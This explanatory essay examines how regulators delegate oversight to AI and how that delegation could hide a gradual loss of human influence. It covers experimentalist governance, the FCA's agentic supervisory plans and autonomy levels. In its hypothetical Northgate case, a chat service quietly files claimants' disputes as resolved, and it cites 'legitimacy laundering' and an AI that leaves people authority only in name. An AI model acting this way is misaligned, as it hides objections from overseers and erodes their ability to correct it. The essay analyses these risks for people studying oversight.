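# Supervisory technology and the delegation of regulatory oversight to AI

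## Supervisory technology and the oversight cycle

Supervisory technology, or suptech, is technology that a regulator uses to do its own supervisory work: collecting data from the firms it oversees, checking that data, looking for signs of trouble and deciding where to send inspectors. Today it is often artificial intelligence. The word comes from finance. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, traces it to the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which coined it in 2017. The Authority wanted to supervise more effectively and to lighten the compliance burden on firms. A year later, Broeders and Prenio defined suptech as supervisors' use of innovative technologies to support supervision, the definition most people now use. The word "innovative" excludes the databases supervisors have had for decades and limits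 the term to machine learning, analysis of very large datasets and similar newer tools.

Firms use a counterpart to suptech, usually called regtech (regulatory technology), to help them comply with the rules. A bank that uses a program to fill in its quarterly return is using regtech, and the regulator that runs a program over the return is using suptech. The terms depend on whose job the software does, so both sides could license the same underlying model from the same supplier.

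Demand for suptech grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, which exposed how little supervisors knew about the firms they oversaw. Regulators responded by ordering firms to report far more information, which they then had to process. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* (2026), a brief on financial regulators in developing economies, describes how international standard-setters recommended that supervisors try new technologies just to keep up. The brief also lists uses well outside supervision itself, such as processing responses to a consultation, finding overlaps with existing regulations and tidying the wording of a new rule.

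### Classifiers, language models and agents

Developers train a classifier to sort cases by giving it past ones with known outcomes, such as whether a lender cheated its customers. The program finds the combinations of features that went with each outcome and uses them to score new cases. The score mostly measures how closely a case resembles past problems, so a new kind of problem may well score low. The regulator picks a threshold, and cases that score above it get attention. A low threshold overwhelms examiners with false alarms, while a high one misses more real problems. In India, a pilot by CGAP and the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub did this kind of sorting, using automated text analysis to identify harmful, unregulated lending apps, which then went onto a watch list.

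A language model is a neural network that has learned the patterns of language, and a good deal of factual information, from a very large body of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In a regulator's office it can condense a 200-page filing to one page, pull the fee schedule out of a consumer contract, or draft a letter to a firm. Regulated firms use language models too. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models across academic fields, lists financial summaries, audit reports and tax memos among the documents that the models now help to draft. Their typical errors are fluent sentences that are false and fluent summaries that leave out the important paragraph. Because of such errors, the survey discusses methods that tie each output to a cited passage or table.

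An agent carries out a task of several steps and can use other software along the way. Most current agents are built around a language model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes developers adding planning and the ability to act on the surroundings to this model. In finance, according to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), the system splits a complicated problem into sub-tasks, then uses market feeds, knowledge bases and calculators to solve them. A supervisory agent might fetch a firm's last five returns, compute the trend in its losses, compare the trend with similar firms and write up the result. If it fetches the wrong firm's returns at the start, the conclusion can be worthless even if every later step is flawless. According to CGAP, regulators in developing economies have begun to plan for agents in complaint analysis and in risk and compliance assessments.

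### Experimentalist oversight

Regulation follows a repeated sequence called the oversight cycle. Someone sets goals, firms or public bodies report on their progress, someone reviews the reports, and eventually someone revises the goals. In much traditional regulation, revision is slow and rare. A legislature passes a law, officials enforce it, and the text doesn't change for many years.

Charles Sabel, of Columbia Law School, and Jonathan Zeitlin, then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, noticed that a good deal of European Union rule-making had stopped working that way. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference* (a working paper that became a journal article in 2008), gave the pattern a name, experimentalist governance; the narrower term "experimentalist oversight" fits when the subject is supervision. It has four elements, which Sabel and Zeitlin later set out as a numbered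 definition. In paraphrase:

1. Central and local bodies, with outside stakeholders, agree on broad goals and on ways to measure progress, and treat both as provisional.
2. The local bodies (national ministries, say, or regulators) have wide freedom in how they pursue the goals.
3. In exchange, they report regularly and submit to peer review, in which others doing the same job compare and question their results.
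4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the procedures in the light of what the reviews turned up.

Sabel and Zeitlin insist that no particular institution has to perform any of these four functions. Several devices can share the monitoring, and a single formal peer review can compare methods, expose a government to its critics and reshape the common goals. They were thinking of committees, agencies and forums, but their point is awkward for anyone bringing in AI. If only the function matters, an organisation can hand it to software without changing its organisational chart, and the cycle will look intact from outside.

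One reason to have peers do the reviewing is that very often nobody knows what good performance looks like. The textbook picture of accountability assumes that the principal knows this, and can therefore give a subordinate instructions and check performance against them. (Economists call the subordinate an "agent", a term unrelated to AI agents.) Sabel and Zeitlin take up a model by Nicolaides and colleagues in which the EU, as principal, has many national administrations under it and only a vague idea of its own goals. Each administration bends the instructions to suit itself. Sometimes this is plain self-interest, and sometimes it reveals an option that the principal had overlooked and likes better than anything it had considered. If the principal strictly enforced its instructions, it would punish these discoveries along with the abuse.

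The solution is to ask the local body for an explanation instead of obedience. It must show how it considered its effects on others and give adequate reasons for its choices to people who know the work and can judge those reasons. Nicolaides and colleagues argue that "only peers have the same knowledge to evaluate the agent's explanations". Peer review works as a control because a water official can't easily satisfy another water official with a weak excuse. It also teaches, because the other official may have found a better way of doing the job. Sabel and Zeitlin call the result dynamic accountability, in which a body answers for its choices even though those choices may change the rules.

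Their illustration, to which Sabel and Zeitlin returned in a 2012 handbook chapter, is the EU's Water Framework Directive. Adopted in 2000, it replaced seven detailed directives from the 1970s and required member states to bring their waters to "good status" by 2015, but left much of the meaning of good status open. In 2001 the national water directors set up a forum that the directive had never mentioned, the Common Implementation Strategy. Its working groups drew on national practice to write non-binding guidance on indicators and values for water quality, which they treated as open to updating. Member states reported their river plans and monitoring programmes to the European Commission, which scored progress against benchmarks from the forum. Lessons from the forum fed into proposals for further legislation, and the forum also reviewed and changed its own structure every two years.

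Sabel and Zeitlin concede that peer review cannot compel compliance on its own. Participants can ignore the recommendations, take part only for form's sake, or shape the information they provide to look good. As a remedy, they describe a penalty default, a fallback rule so unattractive to everyone that honest cooperation becomes the better option. For instance, when talks among Europe's electricity regulators and companies stalled, the European Commission threatened to apply competition law, which might have left the obstructive parties worse off than a compromise.

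*Learning from Difference* describes the institutions as their designers intended them, and says that the evidence did not allow a comprehensive assessment of their effectiveness. Later case studies are mixed. The European Union Studies Association's review of *Extending Experimentalist Governance*, a book on the EU's influence abroad, reports that one chapter found little evidence of the pattern and spoke of "experimentalism as an empty shell". The chapter on chemicals regulation found some of the elements, and the one on the timber trade found a fairly clear instance. The four elements therefore describe the design well, but a body that has all four on paper may not be learning anything.

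### The appeal for AI governance

Sabel and Zeitlin (2012), in *Experimentalist governance*, present this form of governance as a response to a world in which people cannot set precise goals in advance and must discover them while solving the problem. *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* also recommends it for policy areas where both the problem and its solution are uncertain. The social effects of AI fit that description about as well as anything does.

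In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, political scientist Ben Crum (2025) compares AI with earlier targets of EU digital law. Privacy and defamation had long histories before the internet, so legislators had something to build on. AI raises uncertainties with much less precedent, from its effect on the job market to the possibility that systems pursue purposes of their own. Crum finds the EU's AI Act largely procedural and open-ended, closer to one experiment among several than to a finished world standard. He offers this as a forecast because the Act was too new for anyone to measure its influence.

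In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue for humility, using the example of early steam trains. Authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. Regulators of AI could also be worrying about the wrong risk, but waiting for certainty doesn't solve the problem, because society changes in the meantime. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think the dilemma disappears once regulators stop assuming they have only one chance to get the rules right. They admit that revising rules is difficult in practice, since political consensus is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability.

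*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) goes further and treats uncertainty as a permanent feature of complex systems that more research will not remove. It therefore argues that regulators should evaluate outcomes across the whole system and put less weight on whether each firm followed the procedure. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise calls for governance that does not depend on a single forecast of AI progress up to 2030.

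These arguments support the view that the form suits the problem, but none shows that an experimentalist regulator has governed AI better than a conventional one. Sabel and Zeitlin also name two conditions for the form: policymakers recognise that they do not know how to reach their goals, and no single actor can impose a solution without regard to the others. AI policy easily meets the first but only partly meets the second. The second holds between countries, the level Crum writes about, but a national regulator can usually impose its will on the firms it licenses. Within one country, the natural peers are probably supervisory teams, regional offices or sister agencies, with the firms supplying the reports.

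### One task, done two ways

A hypothetical regulator receives 10,000 reports a year, 100 of which conceal a serious problem, but it does not know which 100. These figures were chosen for easy arithmetic and do not estimate any real regulator's caseload, but real screening shares the difficulties that such a low proportion creates. An examiner who picks reports at random will read about a hundred for each concealed problem. A program that passed every report as sound would be right 99% of the time without finding a single problem, so this regulator could not judge a program's usefulness from a supplier's claim of "99% accuracy".

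Suppose the regulator buys a language model that summarises each report and marks it "no concerns" or "refer". The regulator can use the model in two ways.

In the first arrangement, an examiner opens every report alongside its summary. She reads as much of the original as she thinks necessary, then decides whether to close the file or open an inquiry. This is assistance, because the system's output informs her decision and the file stays open until she makes it.

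In the second arrangement, any report marked "no concerns" closes automatically after ten working days unless an examiner reopens it, and examiners see only the "refer" pile. This is delegation, which means letting an AI system do a task so that its output takes effect unless a person steps in. The two arrangements can use the same model, summaries and marks, but their defaults differ. If the model wrongly passes one of the 100 bad reports, an examiner still receives it under the first arrangement, but under the second somebody would have to look for it with no particular reason to do so.

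If a proper reading takes half a day, 10,000 reports take 5,000 working days, or a year's work for about 23 full-time examiners at 220 days each. A regulator with six examiners therefore has a strong reason to delegate. It may also come to delegate gradually, without deciding to. An examiner with sixty files to close by evening will start to trust the model's assessment. If she approves all sixty unread, the model in effect makes the decisions, even though the procedure manual still describes its role as assistance. CGAP lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubts, among the main risks of AI in supervision.

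Firms and regulators face the same choice between assistance and delegation at every stage of the oversight cycle. A firm can let AI write its report, the regulator can let AI read it, and other AI systems can compare the results across firms and draft the revised rule. Sabel and Zeitlin's case for the cycle rested on people who know the work questioning other people who know the work. If AI systems do the reporting, reviewing and revising, it is unclear how much learning and control would remain, and which of those functions people would have to keep for the cycle still to work. This is hardest to answer when the cycle has to detect gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the people they depended on, because the overseers may be losing influence in the same way as the people they oversee.

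## Why delegated oversight could miss a loss of human influence

A regulator can reread a sample of closed files to count missed cases, but it has no similar set of files to check for a loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power. The first three steps below paraphrase the paper's account of the state, and the rest apply that account to the oversight cycle.

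1. Public institutions have served people partly because they needed them, as taxpayers, staff, soldiers and willing followers of the rules.
2. AI can take over much of this work, and competition and cost give institutions reasons to let it.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them, even if every law, election and signature stays in place.
4. Oversight is work too, and the same reasons apply to it. AI comes to write the reports, read them and draft the revised goals.
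5. From then on the oversight cycle is part of what it measures. When people lose influence inside the cycle, they also become less likely to notice a loss outside it.
6. The cycle could therefore keep producing good reports while people lose influence over the institutions it covers, and over the cycle as well.

Delegated oversight could miss a loss of human influence even if the AI is accurate and not hostile. This argument doesn't establish how likely it is that such a loss is going undetected.

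### How much evidence each step has

Historical evidence supports the claim that institutions serve the people they need. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for money, labour and soldiers. States that needed educated workers and motivated armies paid for schools and extended political rights. By contrast, rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, can ignore citizens whom they barely tax. Nobody has yet observed a state that lives on the profits of AI, so extending this evidence from oil to AI relies on an analogy, though a fairly close one.

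*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, accepts that states may neglect citizens whose labour has lost its value, but it expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials rather than leave human hands altogether. It guesses that, if developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This disagreement matters less for oversight than it might seem, because a benefit claimant who can no longer get a decision changed has lost influence whether it went to the software or to the few people who control it.

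People can also lose influence while keeping their formal powers. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep all power for himself, and then had more paperwork than one man could read. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply, but he generally approved what they had drafted. In the comments under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit writes that British kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds, while today His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects money in the King's name and he has almost no say. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since one was executed and another lost his throne. The objection seems right, so the British case shows that a title can outlast the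 power behind it, but not that the power can slip away unnoticed.

Why would oversight go the same way as other work? Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that once AI can make recommendations quickly, human deliberation starts to look like a cost, and institutions cut costs. People then get less practice at deliberating and do it less well, so the case for cutting it further improves. Sahoo puts this into an equation:

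C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δ·D(t) − α·U(t))

C is people's capacity to contest AI recommendations, D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and U is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. At these values, an institution that delegates everything and never exercises its own judgement loses 17% of its capacity a year, and more than half within four years.

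Sahoo's simulations reach a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, but that estimate deserves little weight. The equation as written has no term that would let capacity grow back, so any steady delegation eventually reduces it to nothing. This largely guarantees the finding that ordinary safeguards only delay the loss. One of the sources for the rate of decay is a psychology paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. A check against American budgets puts federal spending on prevention before the 2008 crisis at $150 billion and also at about 86% of all federal spending. Both can't be true, because the total budget was more than two trillion dollars. The mechanism is still plausible, but Sahoo's simulations don't test it.

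The claim that oversight becomes part of what it measures is conceptual. Suppose a regulator asks banks how much control people still have over lending decisions. One AI system drafts the banks' answers, another grades them, and a third proposes next year's questions. If people also lose control of the grading and the questions, nobody is well placed to notice that they have lost control of the lending. Kulveit and colleagues note briefly that human review of AI decisions "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition", and add that many of the systems worth measuring have no external reference point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition, and that people might not detect small losses of control until they have already ceded authority.

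*Minimal Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI systems that delegate to and check one another, warns that the process that keeps output good can destroy the information people need to decide how far to trust it. For instance, if a second system corrects the first one's mistakes before anyone sees them, the output stays good but nobody learns how often the first system makes them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual problem leaves people time to understand it as it unfolds and to respond with AI's help. This argument is persuasive except that it assumes somebody can see the problem developing, and the oversight cycle is one of the main ways they would see it.

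### Three losses behind one good report

A hypothetical inspectorate oversees forty local benefit offices that use AI to assess claims. Its goal is for caseworkers and claimants to keep a real say in the results, so it tracks the share of refusals that a caseworker approved, the number of appeals, and whether each office has a plan for working without AI. Five years ago, the inspectorate and the offices delegated annual reporting and review to AI, which now drafts each office's report, reads all forty, ranks the offices and updates the measures.

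The Northgate office is near the top of the latest ranking. Accurate figures show that its caseworkers approved 100% of refusals and that its appeals have fallen from 900 to 300 a year. The plan is also in place.

People may see only what the system shows them. Northgate's claimants now deal with a chat service that explains each refusal clearly and politely. When a claimant writes back to dispute the decision and ask for a person, the service explains again and files the exchange as a resolved enquiry. Several hundred disputes a year end this way and are never counted as appeals. The reviewing system looks for offices with rising appeals, so it lists Northgate as a good example. An inspector could find the disputes, but she would have to request the messages, and she would have no particular reason to do so.

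This kind of loss has happened in practice. Niu describes how the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to sort childcare-benefit applications by fraud risk, with dual nationality as one of the warning signs. Applicants with high scores were sent to strict enforcement and debt collection. Case officers could in theory review any file, but in Niu's account they could not in practice overcome the high-risk label. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the result was an unprecedented injustice. Niu chose the case to illustrate a mechanism, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

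Niu also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digitalised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in the AI sector. Those states may be handling failures out of public view, or they may have fewer failures. Counts of public incidents can't show which explanation is right, and Niu calls the comparison only a "plausibility probe".

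The offices' staff may also stop learning. Northgate's manager used to spend three weeks on the annual report. One year, while trying to explain a rise in refusals among seasonal workers, she noticed that the claim form assumed the same income every month. She then had to defend her figures to managers from other offices, and two of them corrected the same form in their own offices. Today the system drafts the report in an afternoon and answers the other offices' questions in writing. It might well have found the fault in the form sooner than she did, but nobody at Northgate now has to explain the office's decisions to people who would recognise a bad explanation, and after a few years perhaps nobody there will be able to.

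This worry is an inference from Sabel and Zeitlin's view that peer review teaches its participants, not a measured effect of AI. It would be wrong if staff learned as much from reading an excellent report as they once did from writing a mediocre one.

Finally, there may be nobody left who can take the work back from the AI. The inspectorate can cancel its AI contract at ninety days' notice. Under its plan for working without AI, inspectors would read 300 case files from each office, or 12,000 in all. At an hour each, that is a year's work for more than seven people. The inspectorate has two inspectors, both hired after the change, and neither has ever judged a file without the system's summary. The entry in the report is still correct, because the inspectorate does have a plan.

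Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish delegating a task from losing the means to revise the arrangement. People routinely delegate while keeping the power to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Their concern is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". An organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access to a system yet be unable to switch it off because it has no workable alternative.

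Their analysis is conceptual, and they don't treat this outcome as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise and rehearsed transitions all make it easier to stop delegating. They also reserve "permanent disempowerment" for cases with no realistic way to recover. The inspectorate could still recover by hiring and training inspectors, but this would take a few years and a larger budget, which someone would have to request while every report was good.

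Each loss needs a different remedy. If the inspectors could read every chat message, they would find the missing disputes, but Northgate's manager would learn nothing from it. Seven more inspectors would make the plan workable, but they too could spend their days reading summaries.

### Human review was often thin already

Long before AI, officials signed papers without reading them. Sabel and Zeitlin conceded that some bodies join peer review only as a formality. If the old inspectorate skimmed Northgate's report and filed it, delegation has removed very little human influence. Keeping a person in the process may not help much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's risk score in pretrial cases anchored on it and decided no more accurately.

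One answer is that even cursory review kept people inside the institution. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials apply rules with some discretion and can question or refuse orders, so an institution that depends on officials needs enough of them to cooperate. A bored inspector could still recognise a pattern, complain to a journalist or start reading properly after a scandal, and an inspectorate with no human inspectors loses that safeguard.

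But this answer relies on what officials could have done, which may be much more than they did. The Dutch case officers had discretion on paper, and it didn't prevent the injustice. Anyone who applies the argument to a particular office should therefore find out what its reviewers caught before the office adopted AI. If they caught almost nothing, delegation hasn't made the office any worse at noticing problems. The remaining concern is whether it could ever start reviewing properly again.

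### A regulator without AI may see less

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that oversight today mostly happens after the fact and depends on information from the regulated firm. It argues that regulators should monitor autonomous systems while they run, which it says is "only really possible through automation". The Mills Review, a British review of AI in financial services, has recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority develop a supervisory model built on AI agents. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly argues that the public and legislators could use AI to follow government material that is now too complex for them to scrutinise.

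The earlier example supports the objection. Its six examiners, at two reports a day each, can review 2,640 of the 10,000 reports in a year. If they choose reports at random and miss nothing, they will find about 26 of the 100 serious problems. A system that flagged 60 would catch more than twice as many.

Supervisory technology does improve what a regulator knows about firms, but the regulator can at the same time know less each year about whether its own staff could still do the work. Flagged reports don't measure that ability, however many there are. Human reading is also useful for a separate reason. Examiners who choose some files without the system's help get a view of firms that doesn't depend on the system, however good it is.

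Most of the objection still holds, since this reply only supports keeping some independent reading alongside the AI. The reply also gets harder to defend as the system improves. If the system flags 95 of the 100 problems, all six examiners could spend the whole year reading files at random and expect to find only one or two of the five it missed. Any finance department would question the expense. The reading would maintain the examiners' own ability to judge files, but the number of problems found doesn't measure that.

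### A capable AI might defend people better

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls human decision-makers selfish, close-minded and incompetent. It argues that an AI system that shared people's goals could do better in all three respects, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. It also suggests that many problems of oversight would go away if everyone had an AI system to represent their political interests.

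Kulveit replies in the comments by asking whom the government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, the officials at the top end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves particular people, such as a president, the country has moved towards personal dictatorship.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) raises a similar concern for a different reason. It argues from theory that a single AI system with the correct goal of human welfare, and no competitors, could rationally leave people with authority in name only, because a welfare goal places very little value on people's power to overrule the system. An AI that looked after people extremely well could therefore still take that power away.

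The critic also asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and adjust the system's goals, and why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. Those are good questions, and neither Kulveit's dilemma nor a theoretical derivation shows that officials would fail to react.

Delegated oversight also makes it harder for officials to know when the system needs adjusting, because in a fully delegated cycle they find out from AI. The AI's reports may be just as favorable when it serves the institution at people's expense as when it defends their interests. Sahoo describes an extreme version called "legitimacy laundering", in which people see their objections logged in an official register and apparently audited, but don't notice that the auditors are also AI systems and that objections almost never succeed.

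This reply also has a limit, because it doesn't show that handing oversight to the AI would be a mistake. Patients can't fully check their surgeons, and they are usually right to trust them. If the AI is as good as the critic supposes, handing over oversight may be the better choice even for people who can't verify that. The reply does give them a reason to keep some way of finding out if they were wrong.

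### Outcomes may matter more than who does the work

The same critic would judge decisions by whether they are good for people or match what people would have wanted. On this view, nothing is lost if AI makes nearly all of them. If Northgate's claimants get correct payments sooner than before, it seems perverse to complain that no caseworker thought hard about their claims.

Somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome and keep revising that decision, which is a job for the oversight cycle. Sahoo argues that a system built around the values of 2026 could keep pursuing them long after people had changed their minds. Its outcomes would still be excellent by the measures of 2026. Kulveit and colleagues likewise describe a prosperous society in which people live well but no longer decide where its resources go.

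Someone who cares only about welfare can accept all this and still not mind. People disagree about whether having a say is valuable in itself or only as protection against things going wrong, and inspection reports can't settle that disagreement because it is about values. The objection is also right that "who does the work" is a poor measure, since Northgate's caseworkers approved every refusal.

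Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of meaningful agency partly answers the objection. They define it as people's practical ability to shape the objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangement, which doesn't require supervising every action. That ability is also partly a matter of outcomes, because an inspector can check what happens when someone objects. At Northgate, she would count how many refusals changed after a claimant disputed them, and she would have to include the disputes that the chat service filed as resolved.

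## Listing what has been delegated, and how far

Anyone who designs or judges an oversight cycle first needs a list of the steps that AI already performs in it. An IT department's list of products, such as a summarising tool, a risk score and a drafting assistant, would record suppliers and renewal dates but not these steps. Such a list wouldn't have helped the inspectorate with Northgate, where the trouble came from a single step, when the chat service filed a dispute as resolved.

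An inventory of delegation has one row for each step of the cycle. Whoever compiles it answers five questions about the step:

1. Who chooses the cases?
2. Who reads the source material?
3. Who decides?
4. What happens if nobody acts?
5. Who can reverse the result?

Choosing comes first because a case that nobody chooses is never read or decided. The source material is the original return, complaint or chat log, so an examiner who reads only the system's summary doesn't count as its reader. The decider is whoever's judgement settles the outcome, who may not be the person whose name is on the letter. The fourth question distinguishes assistance from delegation.

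An answer to the question about reversal is too generous if it relies only on the firm's ability to appeal. A firm will complain about an undeserved penalty, and can usually appeal, but it has no reason to complain when its bad report passes as sound. To undo a mistake in the firm's favour, somebody inside the regulator needs the authority to reopen the file, a reason to look at it and enough skill to judge it without the system. If no such person exists, the entry should say that nobody can reverse the mistake.

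The regulator with 10,000 reports a year shows why the rows have to be narrow. If its "no concerns" files close automatically and the model refers 1,000 reports to an examiner, someone filling in a single row for "report review" would probably still write that an examiner decides. That would be true of only a tenth of the reports. Two rows would show that an examiner reads and decides on the 1,000 referred reports, while the model chooses, reads and decides on the other 9,000, whose files close unless someone acts.

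A regulator should compile the list from the software's settings and last month's logs, because the procedure manual may describe an arrangement that staff have abandoned. The list also goes out of date, since a supplier's update, a hiring freeze or a new reporting duty can change how far a task is delegated without anyone deciding to delegate more.

### Why the surveys disagree

Published surveys give very different impressions of how much regulators use AI. One reports that about three quarters of supervisory authorities use it, and another is best known for a figure of 2%.

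The high figure comes from Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026). When asked where they applied AI tools, nine of the 35 institutions that answered (25.7%) chose "no AI use at present". The other 26, or 74.3%, count as users (the article rounds this up to "more than 75%"). An authority that had rebuilt its supervision around AI would count the same as one whose staff only used it to summarise long documents, and summarising was the most common use. A year earlier, Central Banking put the share of users at 24.2%. Use may well have tripled, but in a sample of 35 each institution moves the result by almost three percentage points, and a change in who answered could account for some of the increase.

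The 2% comes from the State of SupTech Report 2025, for which the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions surveyed 148 supervisory authorities. It covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, and not the classifiers that many regulators have run for years. An S&P Global article by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, with guest authors from Digital Transformation Solutions, gives the full breakdown. Generative AI was not yet applicable to the work of 36% of authorities, and 30% were exploring it. Another 16% had pilots, 16% had limited deployment, and 2%, or about three authorities, had sustained deployment with continuous improvement. In total, 34% had at least a pilot.

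In April 2026 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published a report covering 130 authorities, few of which had reached an advanced stage. Fernández and colleagues cite its finding that around 28% of supervisors use agents, including in pilots. They consider this somewhat higher than their own account, in which only a handful of supervisors were prototyping agents and testing them on low-risk work.

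The surveys can all be right because they cover different technologies, distinguish trying from using in different ways, and were answered by different authorities at different times. The 74% figure helps show whether regulators have heard of AI. The 2% figure, or perhaps the 18% with any deployment at all, is a better guide to whether generative AI has become part of their normal work.

These percentages don't measure delegation, though. An authority could have no language models but use a ten-year-old classifier that automatically closes every low-scoring file. It would count as an AI user in the first survey, could answer "not applicable" in the second and wouldn't appear among the users of agents. It would still have delegated more than an authority whose staff use the newest agents to summarise meetings.

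Individual tools are more informative. Fernández and colleagues describe one at the French prudential regulator that extracts features from life-insurance documents and ranks the products by complexity to help supervisors decide where to look. Italy's securities regulator, working with the University of Trento, has a system that searches green-bond disclosures for misleading claims and has cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes. At a central bank the researchers interviewed, an agent picks out high-risk categories and suggests next steps to analysts, which has cut a week's review to less than a day. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority scans public tender data for patterns that may point to bid-rigging.

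In these examples the AI does much of the choosing and reading, and people officially keep the decision. The examples are hand-picked successes, so they don't establish how common the pattern is, but they do show why it helps to check in the row how much the examiner still reads. If she now has ten minutes for a disclosure that used to take four hours, she can't be reading everything her predecessor read, even if she still makes the final decision.

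### The Financial Conduct Authority's plan

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, has announced its intentions in stages and in enough detail to apply the inventory to them.

In his June speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi (2026) said the regulator was "exploring" AI agents as a "first responder" for wholesale markets, where banks, funds and other professionals trade. The FCA receives a billion rows of data a day, and Rathi wants agents to go through it alongside human supervisors so that the FCA can tackle market abuse faster.

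A review that the FCA's board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of the FCA's executive directors, followed on 6 July. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) makes seven recommendations for the board to consider, so they were not policy at that point. The sixth is for an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents would take part in all of the FCA's work, from authorising firms to enforcement.

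Mills mainly argues that some harms can't be seen from inside any one firm. If many lenders use the same AI model and its supplier updates it, each lender may notice a change too small to act on, and the harm may be widespread before anyone connects these changes. A regulator that watches results across all the lenders could catch it earlier. Mills also told the *Financial Times*, "It is an arms race", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026).

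On 19 October the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, Jessica Rusu, announced in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), that the regulator intends to become an "agentic regulator". The National Law Review reports that the first responder will supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions. The FCA is also building AI tools to oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms that come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028. The stated aim is to free supervisors for more complex work.

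The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that the FCA is acting on six of the seven recommendations. The exception seems to be a new public service for financial guidance, for which the FCA prefers to build on existing projects, so the agentic supervisory model would be among the six. The FCA has also given firms machine-readable access to its rulebook and is working on machine-readable data collection, both of which would make it easier for software systems to exchange information.

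Three days after Rusu's speech, Rathi prepared another for a City of London dinner. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), he suggested that agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, leaving difficult judgements to human specialists. The first responder was still in development in October, so all of this describes a design, and the inventory can show only whether that design is complete.

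### Five levels, named after the person

Mills uses a scale of five autonomy levels to describe how far an AI system acts without a person. The scale is adapted from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. Each level is named for the person's role, so at the Consultant level the human is the consultant.

| Level | Person's role | What the AI does | Supervisory work at this level |
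|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand | Searching, summarising, drafting and checking |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | The same tasks, with humans still fully in control |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, while the person gives guidance | Monitoring risk indicators, linking evidence across firms and proposing enquiries |
| 4 | Approver | Acts, while the person signs off key steps | Preparing information requests and findings for approval, and escalating outliers |
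| 5 | Observer | Acts within set limits, while the person monitors | None: Mills advises the FCA not to go this far |

Mills recommends that the FCA develop its AI to the Consultant and Approver levels and no further. Human supervisors would remain responsible for the key decisions. At the Observer level, a person only sets the limits and reviews the results afterwards, which Mills thinks creates deeper problems of accountability and redress.

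This boundary is loose. In his executive summary, Mills describes the Consultant level as one where AI recommends "while the human decides", but in the diagram that defines the levels, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. Deciding and being consulted are quite different jobs for a supervisor, yet a regulator could claim the Consultant level with either. At the Approver level, the person signs off "key" steps, so somebody has to decide which steps are key. If they choose very few, the result will be hard to tell apart from the Observer level.

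One system can also have different levels of delegation for different tasks. An agent might need a signature before it sends a letter but choose which firms to write to without anyone's permission. A single level for the whole system would hide that difference, so the inventory has separate columns for choosing and deciding.

### Agents that write to agents

The most novel part of the plan would change how a regulator and a firm communicate. At present, people at a firm work out what the rules require, gather evidence and submit a return. Supervisors compare it with what they expected and ask follow-up questions. Mills proposes that supervisory agents do more of this work. They would sort submissions, test the evidence, generate requests for more and log open issues. Firms could also use their own agents to deal with the regulator's.

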